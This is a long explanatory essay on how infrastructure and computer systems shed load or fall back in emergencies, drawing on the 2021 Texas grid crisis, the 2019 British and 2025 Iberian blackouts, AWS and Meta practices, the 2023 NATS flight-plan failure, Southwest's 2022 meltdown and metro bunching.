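At 1:20 a.m. ERCOT declared a level 3 energy emergency and ordered utilities to cut off 1,000 MW of ordinary demand. The grid's frequency returned to 60 Hz within six minutes. It then fell again because the grid lost more than 3,200 MW of generation between 1:35 and 1:49 a.m., while ERCOT ordered only another 1,000 MW of cuts, at 1:45. Operators who shed load in small blocks avoid cutting off people who might not need to lose power, but that night generation was falling faster than the cuts could reduce demand.

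At 1:51 a.m. the frequency dropped below 59.4 Hz. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, protective relays at many power stations would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, more than a quarter of what was still running. ERCOT had ordered 3,000 MW of cuts at 1:50 and added 3,500 MW at 1:55. The frequency climbed back above 59.4 Hz after four minutes and 23 seconds. By 2 a.m. ERCOT had ordered cuts of 10,500 MW in 40 minutes, about a sixth of demand.

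The relay settings were little help during those minutes. The power stations' nine-minute timers started at 59.4 Hz, but the first stage of automatic load shedding was set to 59.3 Hz. The frequency bottomed out at 59.304 Hz, so the timers ran while nearly all the load-shedding relays stayed closed. Some relays act slightly early, and these cut about 276 MW of demand. People had to arrange by telephone the load shedding that the relays would have done if the frequency had fallen another 0.004 Hz.

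FERC and NERC say that losing the 17,000 MW could have blacked out the whole ERCOT grid, but that only a detailed simulation could show how far a collapse would have spread if the first stage of relays had acted. A sudden automatic cut on top of the manual ones could have pushed the frequency or the local voltage too high and tripped more power stations. Even so, the events are strong evidence for shedding load, because each large cut raised the frequency and the operators had no other measure left that was big enough.

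The cuts then grew to 20,000 MW by the evening of 15 February, and ERCOT did not order the last of the load restored until late on 17 February. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the cold spell, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia or carbon monoxide poisoning. A collapse of the whole grid would very probably have been worse, but a degraded mode that lasts for days in freezing weather is still a disaster.

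### Why the Texas outages did not rotate

Utilities can rotate an outage only among circuits they are free to switch off. In Texas, they had to reserve circuits carrying at least 25% of demand for automatic relays, as a last defence. They also exempted circuits that fed critical customers such as hospitals and police stations, which spared the homes on those circuits. Operators had to cut 14 to 28% of demand on 15 and 16 February using only the remaining circuits.

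Let *s* be the share of demand that operators must cut, *u* the share held back for the relays and *k* the share on critical circuits. If utilities rotate the outages perfectly, each remaining circuit is off for this fraction of the time:

fraction of time off = *s* ÷ (1 − *u* − *k*)

Suppose, for illustration, that critical circuits carry 30% of demand and another 25% is held back for the relays, leaving 45% to rotate. Cutting total demand by 5% would turn each remaining circuit off for about 2 hours 40 minutes a day. A 14% cut would turn each off for seven and a half hours, and a 28% cut for 15 hours. If critical circuits carried 47% of demand instead, the 28% cut would take every remaining circuit, leaving none to rotate. Real utilities do worse than the formula, partly because a house that has gone cold draws extra power when it is reconnected.

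Some Texas utilities had so few circuits left to switch off that they used ones reserved for the relays. North American standards require operators to minimise the overlap between the circuits they switch off manually and those reserved for relays.

Load shedding also reduced the power supply. Most of the natural gas wells and processing plants that the inquiry surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers, so utilities cut off some of them, and gas-fired power stations lost fuel. Frozen equipment was already reducing gas production, and storms had brought down power lines, so FERC and NERC could not establish how much of the loss came from load shedding. A Texas law of June 2021 required regulators to write rules for designating critical gas facilities, and allowed the designation only for facilities prepared to operate in severe weather.

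The same storm caused only a small shortage in the Southwest Power Pool, which shed at most 2,718 MW of load, about 6% of its record winter demand, for little more than four hours in total over two days. Its power stations had frozen too, but it and its neighbour MISO could together import nearly 13,000 MW from regions further east, whereas ERCOT's links to other grids could carry only 1,220 MW.

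### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Britain's relays acted on a mild Friday afternoon with no general shortage of power stations. Lightning struck a transmission line at about 4:52 p.m. Small generators connected to local networks disconnected, the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost most of its output, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas-fired station tripped. The automatic reserves had begun to restore the frequency when a gas turbine at Little Barford also failed. By then the total loss was 1,691 MW, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, which was more than the operator's reserves could cover.

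When the grid's frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, the first stage of relays disconnected 931 MW of demand, according to TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*, a consultancy's summary of the operator's findings. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* reports that this happened within 80 seconds of the lightning strike. No human operator could have selected and disconnected 1.1 million customers in that time.

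The relays disconnect whole circuits, regardless of which customers are on them. *What happened on August 9th*, by the UK Energy Research Centre, lists a few hospitals, an airport and a water treatment works among the services affected. Regional network companies choose the circuits in advance, so they could choose circuits with fewer essential services for the first stage if they know which customers are on each one. Ofgem recommended a review of the scheme's effectiveness.

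Reconnection needs a plan as well. Two regional companies began reconnecting customers before the national operator told them to. Ofgem concluded this could have jeopardised the recovery, because demand returning too early can pull the frequency down again. The companies acknowledged a technical breach and paid £1.5 million between them.

The worst disruption was on the railways. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) found that 29 electric trains of two related types shut down within a fifth of a second when the frequency fell below 49.0 Hz. Drivers restarted seven of them. The other 22 needed a technician to board with a laptop, and the operator could at first send only 18 technicians. Two more trains were trapped behind them, and staff evacuated passengers from 30 trains in all. Railways cancelled 371 services completely and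 220 in part.

Those trains shut down at 49.0 Hz, before the frequency reached the 48.8 Hz at which the relays acted, so load shedding did not stop them. The grid's emergency plan treats a brief fall to 48.8 Hz as survivable, and the European standard for railway power supplies sets a lower limit of 47 Hz. But a note to the same standard allows trains to disconnect their motors below 49 Hz, and these trains' software was set to do so. Trains on the Wirral line near Liverpool did lose power because of load shedding, as the relays had cut a supply to the railway.

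Siemens, which built the trains, had made the software stricter to prevent drivers from sending power back into damaged equipment. In the older version, a driver could clear a shutdown by resetting the train's battery system, even after a dangerous electrical fault. The newer version locked the train until a technician had found the cause. Siemens also made low supply frequency trigger this lock, although a train needs no inspection once the frequency is back to normal. The company later accepted that this had been a mistake, and the regulator's report called for a software patch.

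Most faults that lock a train affect one train at a time. A fall in frequency reaches every train on the grid at once, so the rule stranded a whole fleet, much as a blackout stranded the robotaxis in San Francisco. The frequency was below 49 Hz for only about 33 seconds, but full train service took up to a day to return. The grid shed part of its load and was back to normal in under an hour.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

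The blackout in Spain and Portugal is the hardest case for this view, because the relays shed load as planned and the grid collapsed anyway. The problem was excessive voltage rather than overload, since Spain had plenty of generation and was exporting power when the trouble began.

Frequency is normally almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Motors and other equipment with coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby. Transmission lines that carry little current produce more reactive power than they absorb, which raises the voltage. Voltage also tends to rise when equipment that absorbs reactive power disconnects.

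In the half hour before the blackout, the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, was dealing with oscillations, in which power surges back and forth across the grid. Following an agreed procedure, its staff reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and switched off some reactors, which are large coils that hold the voltage down. The oscillations died away, but each measure also raised the voltage.

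ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a summary from the association of European grid operators, describes the sequence of disconnections that followed. At 12:32:57 p.m., a group of wind and solar plants near Granada disconnected, removing 355 MW from the grid. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW a second later. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage and tripped more plants. Some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the official limit because their protection settings were stricter than the rules allowed.

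By 12:33:19, enough generation had disconnected for the frequency to fall, and relays in both countries began to shed load over the next three seconds. They went through all six stages in less than 1.5 seconds, according to *Spain’s Historic Blackout Blamed On Poor Voltage Control*. The relays were responding to a real shortage of generation, but excess voltage had caused it and was still disconnecting power stations. Bialek explains that disconnecting customers raised the voltage further, because it reduced the load on the lines and removed motors that had been absorbing reactive power. Both countries lost power seconds later.

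Bialek reports that the investigation found that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout, because the cascade was already too far advanced. Red Eléctrica (2025) likewise said that its defence systems had activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. The company has an interest in saying so, since in April 2026 Spain's competition authority opened proceedings against it over the blackout. But the European panel, led by operators from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not reach, came to a similar view.

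A better defence would have had to lower the voltage. Spain's shunt reactors could have done this, but staff switched them by hand, and about 42% of their capacity was disconnected when the cascade started. In France, about half of the shunt reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. Wind and solar plants could also have helped, as they do in Portugal, by adjusting the reactive power they absorb. Spanish rules had not required this, and Red Eléctrica began to authorise it only in October 2025. ENTSO-E now recommends that operators update their defence plans to handle fast voltage changes.

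The speed of the event limits what any such update can do. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025*, a March 2026 blog post that reproduces part of the panel's full report, records that the voltage was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds. The European system for classifying incidents doesn't count high voltage as a violation until it has lasted 30 seconds. Anything meant to stop a similar cascade has to act without waiting for a person and distinguish excess voltage from a lack of power.

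### Learned load shedding

A conventional relay measures conditions at one place and disconnects the same circuits every time. A learned controller could use measurements from across the grid to choose where and how much to cut in each emergency. In Texas, it might have made larger cuts a few minutes earlier. In Spain, it might have avoided disconnecting the customers whose motors were holding the voltage down.

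Researchers have built such controllers in simulation. In *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained one by trial and error on a standard model grid with 39 connection points. After a simulated short circuit, it had to shed enough load for the voltage to recover without cutting more than necessary. The researchers reported that it performed better than relays with fixed settings. The controller was trained to correct low voltage, whereas Spain's problem was high voltage.

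Learned load shedding still seems to be a research topic, and the relays in Texas, Britain, Spain and Portugal acted on fixed settings. One obstacle is that large emergencies are too rare to supply much training data, so a controller has to learn from simulated ones. Engineers who had not expected a cascade of excess voltage would probably have left it out of the simulations, just as they left it out of the relays' design. A learned controller would then have had no relevant training for the Iberian blackout, and its response would have been harder to predict than a relay's.

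### Parcel networks at peak

Parcel companies use a similar sequence, but they have days to act, while a grid has seconds. Since parcels can wait, a carrier's main aim is to keep the queue out of its sorting centres. Once trailers fill the yard and parcels cover the floor, staff spend time moving things out of the way, so the centre sorts fewer parcels an hour. In the terms of the invented queue, effective capacity falls when demand is highest.

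When demand exceeds capacity, parcel carriers begin by raising prices. Before the 2020 holiday season, when the pandemic had moved much of American shopping online, the US carrier UPS announced surcharges for its largest shippers and told big customers how much space it could give them. On Cyber Monday, 30 November, it instructed drivers to stop collecting parcels from six large retailers, including Gap, Nike and Macy's, according to the Wall Street Journal. UPS was shedding load by a fixed rule. Once a retailer had used up its allocation, its parcels had to wait until UPS had room.

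The rule protected UPS's network and the customers whose parcels were already in it. The refusal was awkward for the retailers but not dangerous. They could hold the goods, ask shoppers to collect them from a store or find another carrier, but a household that loses its heating has no such options.

Some of the refused parcels appear to have gone to the US Postal Service, which has a legal duty to serve everyone and can't easily turn mail away. That December, postal workers told the Washington Post that private carriers' limits had sent them large volumes, and sorting centres in several cities backed up badly. The Postal Service was also short of staff because of Covid-19, so the refusals can't account for all the delay. But a carrier that measures only its own punctuality will count a cap as a success even if the overload has just moved to another carrier.

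## The case against fallbacks that are rarely used

Many degraded modes start only when something has already gone wrong, perhaps years after the engineers who wrote them changed jobs. A parcel carrier that caps its largest shippers every December finds out each year whether the cap works, but these modes get no such practice. People who run large computer services have become especially wary of them. They argue that a separate emergency mode is itself a hazard because it is seldom tested, runs under the worst conditions the system ever meets, and may handle less demand than the mode it replaces.

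In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, explains why the company "almost never" uses fallbacks. The essay defines fallback as using a different mechanism to achieve the same result, whereas failover repeats the task on another copy of the same system. The software for both follows hand-written rules.

### An outage that a fallback caused

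Around 2001, Amazon began showing delivery times beside products on its website. The times came from a database that was too slow to answer every web server directly, so engineers gave each server a cache, a local store of answers. They also wrote a fallback that made the web server query the database directly if the cache failed.

The fallback worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every web server queried the database, and the database locked up. The website went down because all its servers were waiting for the database to respond. Amazon's warehouses relied on the same database, so they also stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no delivery times.

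Amazon's engineers had added the cache because the database could not handle the load alone, but the fallback they then wrote relied on the database doing so. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for a similar design. The database can handle 300 requests a second, and a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service accept 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. A test on one web server would not have revealed the problem at Amazon, because the extra queries from a single server were harmless.

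Whether a rarely used fallback is worth having depends on how much damage it does when it fails. Suppose a fallback prevents all harm when it works but causes a full outage when it fails, and a full outage is 50 times as bad as missing delivery times. The fallback is then worth having only if it works more than 98% of the time. To show that with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 150 realistic trials without a failure, because 0.98 to the power of 150 is about 0.05. That would take about three years of weekly tests, or 150 years if the fallback ran only in one real emergency a year.

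Engineers can trust a simple fallback with less evidence because they can inspect it. The relays that shed load on power grids rarely act but usually work, and technicians can test each one separately. The relays also reduce the load on the part of the system under strain, whereas Amazon's fallback increased it.

### Working the same way in good times and bad

AWS prefers to make the normal mode more reliable, for example by delivering data before it is needed. Programs on Amazon's rented servers need security credentials, which the company sends out in advance and keeps valid for many hours. If the service that issues them fails, the programs keep using the ones they have. Where a fallback is unavoidable, the essay recommends running it all the time alongside the normal mode and using the results of both, so that faults show up during normal operation.

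A more radical version has no emergency mode. MacCárthaigh (2023), in *Standing on the shoulders of giants*, calls it "constant work" and compares it to a large coffee urn, which does no extra work when a crowd arrives. Amazon uses the idea in Route 53, which directs internet traffic to working servers. Machines called health checkers test the servers every few seconds and send on the results. A checker with ten servers to test might send 10,000 results, 9,990 of them dummies. Other machines combine the results into a table of fixed size and send it out every few seconds, whether or not anything has changed.

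A system that sends every machine a full table of server status every few seconds does the same amount of work even when a power cut takes down thousands of servers at once. A system that recorded each failure separately might have to make millions of changes during the outage. Resending the full table also corrects errors, because a machine that misses one update gets a complete new table seconds later.

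Constant work can be wasteful. Dummy results cost almost nothing to send, but MacCárthaigh concedes that a website that needs 100 servers at its peak would waste money by running all of them overnight. A power grid run this way would keep enough power stations running every day to meet demand on the worst day of the year. Even then, demand could exceed capacity, and the operator would need a rule for whom to refuse. Constant work therefore suits the messages that control infrastructure better than the service it delivers.

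### How an overload outlives its cause

Retries can become an unplanned emergency mode. A service may run for months with hardly any, then receive a flood of them in conditions its engineers never tested. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) drew on years of running large computer services to study overloads that outlast their original cause, as the retry-driven one in Yanacek's essay did. They call these metastable failures.

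Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulate a small example in which a server can answer 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones. A client resends its request every four steps until it gets an answer. Normally the server has room for five more requests per step, and no client waits long enough to retry.

With these settings, recovery depends on how long a queue the surge leaves. If 100 requests are waiting, a new one is answered in about three steps, before its client retries. The queue then shrinks by five requests a step and clears in 20 steps. If 175 are waiting, a new request takes five steps, so its client sends a second copy. Arrivals double to 60 a step, although real demand has returned to 30, and the queue grows by about 25 a step. Once it passes 280, waits exceed eight steps and clients send third copies.

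The tipping point is a queue of about 140 requests, the number the server can answer in four steps. Beyond it, the server enters a state that Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, describes as "Up, but down." It stays busy but spends more and more of its time on copies of requests it has already answered.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. They attribute at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade to such failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. The failures most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted three days. Companies mainly publish reports on severe outages and often leave out details, so the survey provides little evidence of how common metastable failures are in smaller outages.

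Engineers would prefer to find the tipping point before a failure reveals it. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. They raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then lowered it again. With room for 150 requests in the queue, the server had still not recovered half an hour later, but it did recover when the queue was limited to 35. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, and clients retry after five. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so most clients get their answers before they retry.

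The short queue sheds more load during the surge, but the server applies the same limit every day, so it needs no separate emergency mode. Farahbakhsh and colleagues think changing the order of service would be better still. In their example, a server that answered new requests before retries would keep up with all 30 and have capacity left for the backlog. Clients would stop retrying, and nobody would have to cut demand. This works only if the server can tell a retry from a new request and the new requests alone fit within its capacity.

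### Meta's rehearsed emergency mode

Meta has kept a separate emergency mode and practises using it. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that switches off less important features when demand threatens to exceed the capacity of the company's servers. Engineers put a switch in the code for each feature. In one of the paper's examples, the switch stops a model from ranking the comments on a post and lists them in chronological order instead, so a simple fixed rule replaces the model.

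The switches belong to levels, and each level includes the cuts of the milder ones before it.

| Level | Situation it is meant for | Target reduction in a product's demand on servers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Normal operation | None |
| 3 | Small surges, such as New Year's Eve | 5% |
| 2 | Loss of a whole data-centre region | 10% |
| 1 | Rare emergencies, such as a global outage | 20% |

An incident manager chooses the level, following a written policy. Switches on Meta's own servers take effect within seconds. Switches inside phone apps take minutes, or up to half an hour with one of Meta's methods.

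Meta tests the switches on small groups, between 0.01% and 2% of users, and compares these groups with users whose features stay on. Every quarter it briefly applies the switches to everyone. It also diverts traffic from entire data-centre regions at the busiest hour, so that the remaining servers approach overload, and then starts switching features off. Staff rehearse their part in mock emergencies.

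In one test with all traffic diverted from two regions, level 2 reduced the load on Facebook's news feed by 3.2% and on its graph search by 6%. It reduced the load on TAO and Memcache, two storage services behind them, by 2% and 8%. All four figures are below the general 10% target for that level, although products can set their own. The switches saved more in a comparable test without diverted traffic, because the caches already held the data that users wanted. A company that tested only without diverted traffic would overestimate what it could save in a real outage.

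When the level 1 cuts were in force across a whole product, people spent 11% less time in the app, and comments, reactions and similar activity fell by 5%. This loss is substantial, but far smaller than an outage would cause.

On 27 October 2022, an unexpected surge coincided with Facebook's daily peak. Staff moved Defcon to level 3 at about 6:35 a.m. Pacific time and to level 2 at about 7:15, then restored the disabled features at about 8:00. Facebook stayed up. Meza and colleagues report many dozens of uses of Defcon over three years. They work for Meta, and nobody can know how many outages Defcon prevented, but the repeated tests are good evidence that its switches reduce load.

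Defcon avoids the main fault of Amazon's 2001 fallback because every switch removes work. It also needs constant maintenance because the savings change as engineers change the products, so each team has to measure them again at least every three months. Amazon's and Meta's positions are closer than their slogans, since AWS accepts an essential fallback if engineers exercise it as often as they can.

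### British air traffic, 28 August 2023

Failover to an identical copy is also vulnerable, because an input that stops one copy can stop the other. On a public holiday in August 2023, both copies of the software that prepares flight plans for Britain's air traffic controllers stopped within about 20 seconds. NATS, the company that runs the service, then had to rely on people typing in flight plans by hand. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the Civil Aviation Authority commissioned from an independent panel, traces the failure to a single valid flight plan.

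At 8:32 a.m. the software, which follows fixed rules, received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It searched for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were missing from the airline's original plan, and settled on DVL, the code for Deauville in France. DVL did appear in the original plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave Britain long before it arrived. It treated this as corrupt data and shut itself down to keep the data from reaching the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also shut itself down.

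NATS's backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so it protected against a broken machine but not a programming error. NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate codes, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that requirement when it wrote the program. The software processed more than 15 million flight plans before one triggered the error.

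A backup with different software might have kept running, but NATS would have had to test and maintain a second, rarely used program, which AWS warns against. NATS accepts that extra work for its most safety-critical equipment, such as radar and radio. Neither NATS nor its supplier knew of any air traffic service that uses different backup software for flight plans. The panel recommended a review of where NATS uses different software and why. Stopping the primary from passing on a plan that had just shut it down would have taken less work, and the supplier agreed with hindsight that the design should have done this.

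The software typically processed 800 plans in a busy hour, while staff at seven terminals could enter about 60, so they would have needed more than 13 hours to enter one busy hour's plans. They knew the task because they used the terminals every day to correct the few plans that the software rejected. Like Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco, they could handle everyday exceptions but not a failure that sent them everything at once.

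Controllers had four hours of processed plans stored. At 11:00 a.m. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour across British airspace. It cut the limit to 60 at 12:30 p.m., just before the stored plans ran out, and to 30 at 1:00 p.m. The 30-flight limit was half the typing rate because staff had to prioritize changes for aircraft already in the air. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m., and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 6:03 p.m.

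The failure lasted so long partly because an upstream message system kept resending the faulty plan. It held the plan at the front of a queue until the software confirmed that it had processed it. Each time engineers restored the connection, the plan was sent again and the software shut down again, creating a retry loop with a single request. The supplier estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of hearing about the problem, but NATS did not contact it for more than four hours. An on-call engineer had also taken an hour and a half to reach the site for a restart that nobody could do remotely.

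The shutdown protected safety, since NATS recorded no safety incidents as a direct result. But the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. NATS calculated that manually typing in 80% of the volume the software normally handles would take about 200 extra staff and £10.75 million a year, and said manual entry would also introduce more errors. The panel agreed that this was not justified. Even if the extra staff could prevent the entire loss, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years.

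### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

A winter storm disrupted airlines across the United States just before Christmas 2022. Southwest struggled long after most others had recovered, partly because its crew-scheduling system became overloaded, according to Fox Business' *Southwest Airlines reaches $140M settlement with DOT for 2022 holiday debacle*. Such systems are optimisers that assign pilots and cabin crew to flights within the legal limits on working hours.

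Andrew Watterson, Southwest's chief operating officer, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the software could plan around future cancellations but could not repair crew schedules for flights that had already been cancelled. As last-minute cancellations piled up, schedulers had to repair those schedules by hand. They needed to know where each crew was and how many hours it could still work. Much of that information came by telephone, and crews spent hours on hold waiting to report their position.

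Every cancelled flight left a crew in the wrong city, which made later flights harder to staff and caused more cancellations. Southwest recovered by flying only about a third of its schedule for several days while staff matched crews to aircraft again, and it returned to nearly normal service on 30 December. This looks like a metastable failure in which stranded crews had the same effect as retries, and which the airline ended by shedding load. Confirming this would require figures for how fast the schedulers worked and how many new problems each cancellation created.

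The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) reports 16,900 cancelled flights and over two million stranded passengers. The call centre was also overloaded, and customers sometimes heard only a busy signal. The penalty was for poor customer service, missing flight notifications and late refunds. The department did not rule on the scheduling software, and it closed a separate investigation into unrealistic schedules without a finding.

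### The skills of the human backup

NATS and Southwest had too few people for the work, but a large enough staff might still do it badly. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But an operator who only watches loses practice at the skills needed to take over. An operator who takes over suddenly must also first work out the plant's current state, which they would already know if they had been controlling it by hand.

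Operators take over at difficult moments, so they need more skill than they did for the routine work that was automated. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant can draw on years of manual experience that their successors will lack. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because operators get the least practice on them.

Experiments with pilots support part of the argument. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' handling of the controls was rusty but mostly intact, while they had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and recognising instrument failures. If the same is true of other operators, training that covers only the controls will miss the skills that fade most.

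More recent evidence comes from hospitals that use AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop.

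Comparable measurements from railways and grid control rooms seem to be scarce. The CAA review offers some evidence from air traffic control, though it describes training and staffing rather than measuring skill. NATS's second control centre, at Prestwick, had terminals for manual entry, but nobody there was trained to enter a complete flight plan. NATS also told the panel that keeping specialist engineers on site around the clock would take 102 more staff, who might struggle to stay expert. Its existing specialists learn the systems by working on projects, and people employed mainly to wait for failures would do much less of that work. The extra staff would have cost at least £11.5 million a year, which gave NATS a financial reason to object, but its concern about expertise is the same as Bainbridge's.

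### What a realistic drill would test

Software companies rehearse failures by deliberately breaking part of a working system to see whether the rest keeps working, a practice called fault injection. Netflix became known for a program that shuts down its servers at random during working hours. Such tests find many weaknesses, but the choice of fault matters. Shutting down one server would not have exposed the danger in Amazon's fallback, which arose only when all the caches failed together. NATS's backup would probably have passed any test in which the primary lost power. A useful test would have given the primary and the backup the same troublesome flight plan.

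Engineers cannot try every combination of faults, queue lengths and time limits on a live service. Isaacs and colleagues therefore start with a mathematical model that runs in seconds and use it to find settings that look dangerous. They check those settings in a simulation, then on test servers, and only then recommend a stress test of the real service. In one case, however, the share of retries after a surge was 20% higher on the test servers than in the simulation, so an operator who relied on the simulation alone could misjudge the tipping point.

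Staff drills have to include the workload of a real emergency. Entering ten flight plans correctly in a quiet hour shows that staff know the procedure, but the number of aircraft that can fly depends on how many plans they can enter in an hour with hundreds waiting and airlines repeatedly changing their plans to avoid the disruption. Drills also have to continue past the point where any stored data runs out. At NATS, a two-hour drill would have ended before the first flight restrictions began, and a drill on an ordinary weekday would not have tested a failure with the specialist engineer off site.

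Someone also has to practise deciding to cut demand. The CAA review found that no single person at NATS was accountable for managing the whole incident. A drill at Southwest would need to simulate cancellations arriving faster than the schedulers could handle them, because a manager then has to choose between cancelling more flights immediately and hoping the staff catch up.

Operators of physical infrastructure can copy Meta only to a limited extent. Switching off comment ranking for everyone does little harm, but a grid operator cannot black out a city every quarter to test its relays. Operators can rehearse on simulators instead. For example, staff at NATS, the air traffic service, could type the flight plans from a past August holiday into a test system to measure how fast they work under pressure without delaying any flights.

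## Choosing a fallback for a crowded transit line

Metro staff can practise some emergency measures, such as skipping stations, in normal service. Trains in Seoul had skipped stations at least 15 times in 2025 by late November because of protests by a disability-rights group, according to Financial News' *Subway Protest by Disability Rights Group During Morning Commute* (2025). A metro can stop its trains, leave a decision to a person or keep running with less service, so all the rival views on fallback apply. On most lines, fixed rules keep trains a safe distance apart, and people decide when to change the service. Optimisers and learned controllers for these decisions exist mostly in research.

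### How vehicles bunch

Buses that leave the terminal at even intervals rarely stay evenly spaced. Suppose a red light delays one bus by a minute. By the time it reaches the next stop, more passengers than usual are waiting. They take longer to board, so the bus falls further behind. The bus following it finds fewer passengers, leaves sooner and catches up. Engineers call this bunching, and it affects trains too. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Single agent robust deep reinforcement learning for bus fleet control*, note that bunching often starts shortly before the rush hour, when demand jumps or traffic slows. A controller that waits for the peak may therefore act too late.

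The time between one vehicle and the next on the same line is the headway. Passengers who turn up at random are more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one, so uneven headways lengthen the average wait even if the number of trains stays the same. A lecture by an MIT transport researcher, Wilson (2006), in *Real-Time Control Strategies for Rail Transit*, gives the formula:

mean wait = (mean headway ÷ 2) × (1 + *v*²)

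Here *v* is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the headways divided by their mean. If trains come exactly every five minutes, *v* is zero and the mean wait is 2.5 minutes. If the gaps alternate between two and eight minutes, the mean gap is still five minutes, but the standard deviation is three and *v* is 0.6. The mean wait rises to 2.5 × 1.36, or 3.4 minutes. If the trains run in pairs ten minutes apart, *v* is 1 and the mean wait is five minutes, the same as with half as many trains evenly spaced.

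Bunching also wastes space. When the gaps alternate between two and eight minutes, 80% of passengers arrive during the long ones. Suppose each train holds 1,000 people and an average of 700 want to board each one. After a short gap only 280 people try to get on, but after a long gap 1,120 do, and 120 of them are left behind even though the line has room for everyone. The formula assumes that everyone boards the first train to arrive, so it underestimates waiting during an overload.

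### What controllers can do

The usual remedy for bunching is holding, which means keeping a vehicle at a stop for longer than boarding needs. Under the even-headway rule, a vehicle waits until it is midway between its neighbours:

hold = (gap behind − gap ahead) ÷ 2, or zero if the gap ahead is larger

A train that is two minutes behind the one in front and eight minutes ahead of the next would wait three minutes, leaving a gap of five minutes on each side. The longest gap for people further along the line falls from eight minutes to five, but the passengers on board lose three minutes. The rule is fixed and needs only the positions of three trains.

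Controllers have other measures, and each one moves delay from some passengers to others.

| Action | What happens | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | An early vehicle waits at a stop | People in the gap behind it | Passengers on board |
| Short-turning | A train turns back before the end of the line | People waiting for a train in the other direction | Passengers going beyond the turning point |
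| Running express | A late train passes several stations to close a gap | Passengers on board and people waiting further along | People travelling to or from the missed stations |
| Skipping a stop | Trains pass one station, usually because it is unsafe | People already in the crowd there | People travelling to or from that station |
| Limiting boarding | Staff let only some of the waiting passengers on | People at later stations | People left on the platform |
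| Gate metering | Staff admit passengers to the station at a limited rate | Passengers already inside | People queuing outside |
| Closing a station | Nobody enters and trains do not stop | People at risk of being crushed | Users of that station and its neighbours |

An example from Wilson's lecture lets us compare two of these. A blockage delays one train by ten minutes on a line with six-minute headways. At a busy station beyond the blockage, where 20 people arrive each minute, three successive trains come after gaps of 6, 16 and 3 minutes. Holding the train ahead of the delayed one for four minutes changes the gaps to 10, 12 and 3 minutes. Each gap adds 20 × gap² ÷ 2 passenger-minutes of waiting, so the total falls from 3,010 to 2,530.

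Holding the train saves 480 passenger-minutes on the platform but delays everyone on board by four minutes. If a minute on board counts as much as a minute on the platform, the hold reduces total delay at this station only when the train carries fewer than 120 people. Time saved at later stations would raise that limit.

Running the delayed train express past a quieter station saves it one minute, and the gaps at the busy station become 6, 15 and 4 minutes. Waiting at the busy station falls by 240 passenger-minutes. But four people a minute arrive at the quieter station, so after a 16-minute gap the train would pass 64 people waiting there. If they wait three more minutes for the next train, they lose 192 passenger-minutes, and passengers who wanted to get off at that station lose time too. Running express seems to be worth little in this case.

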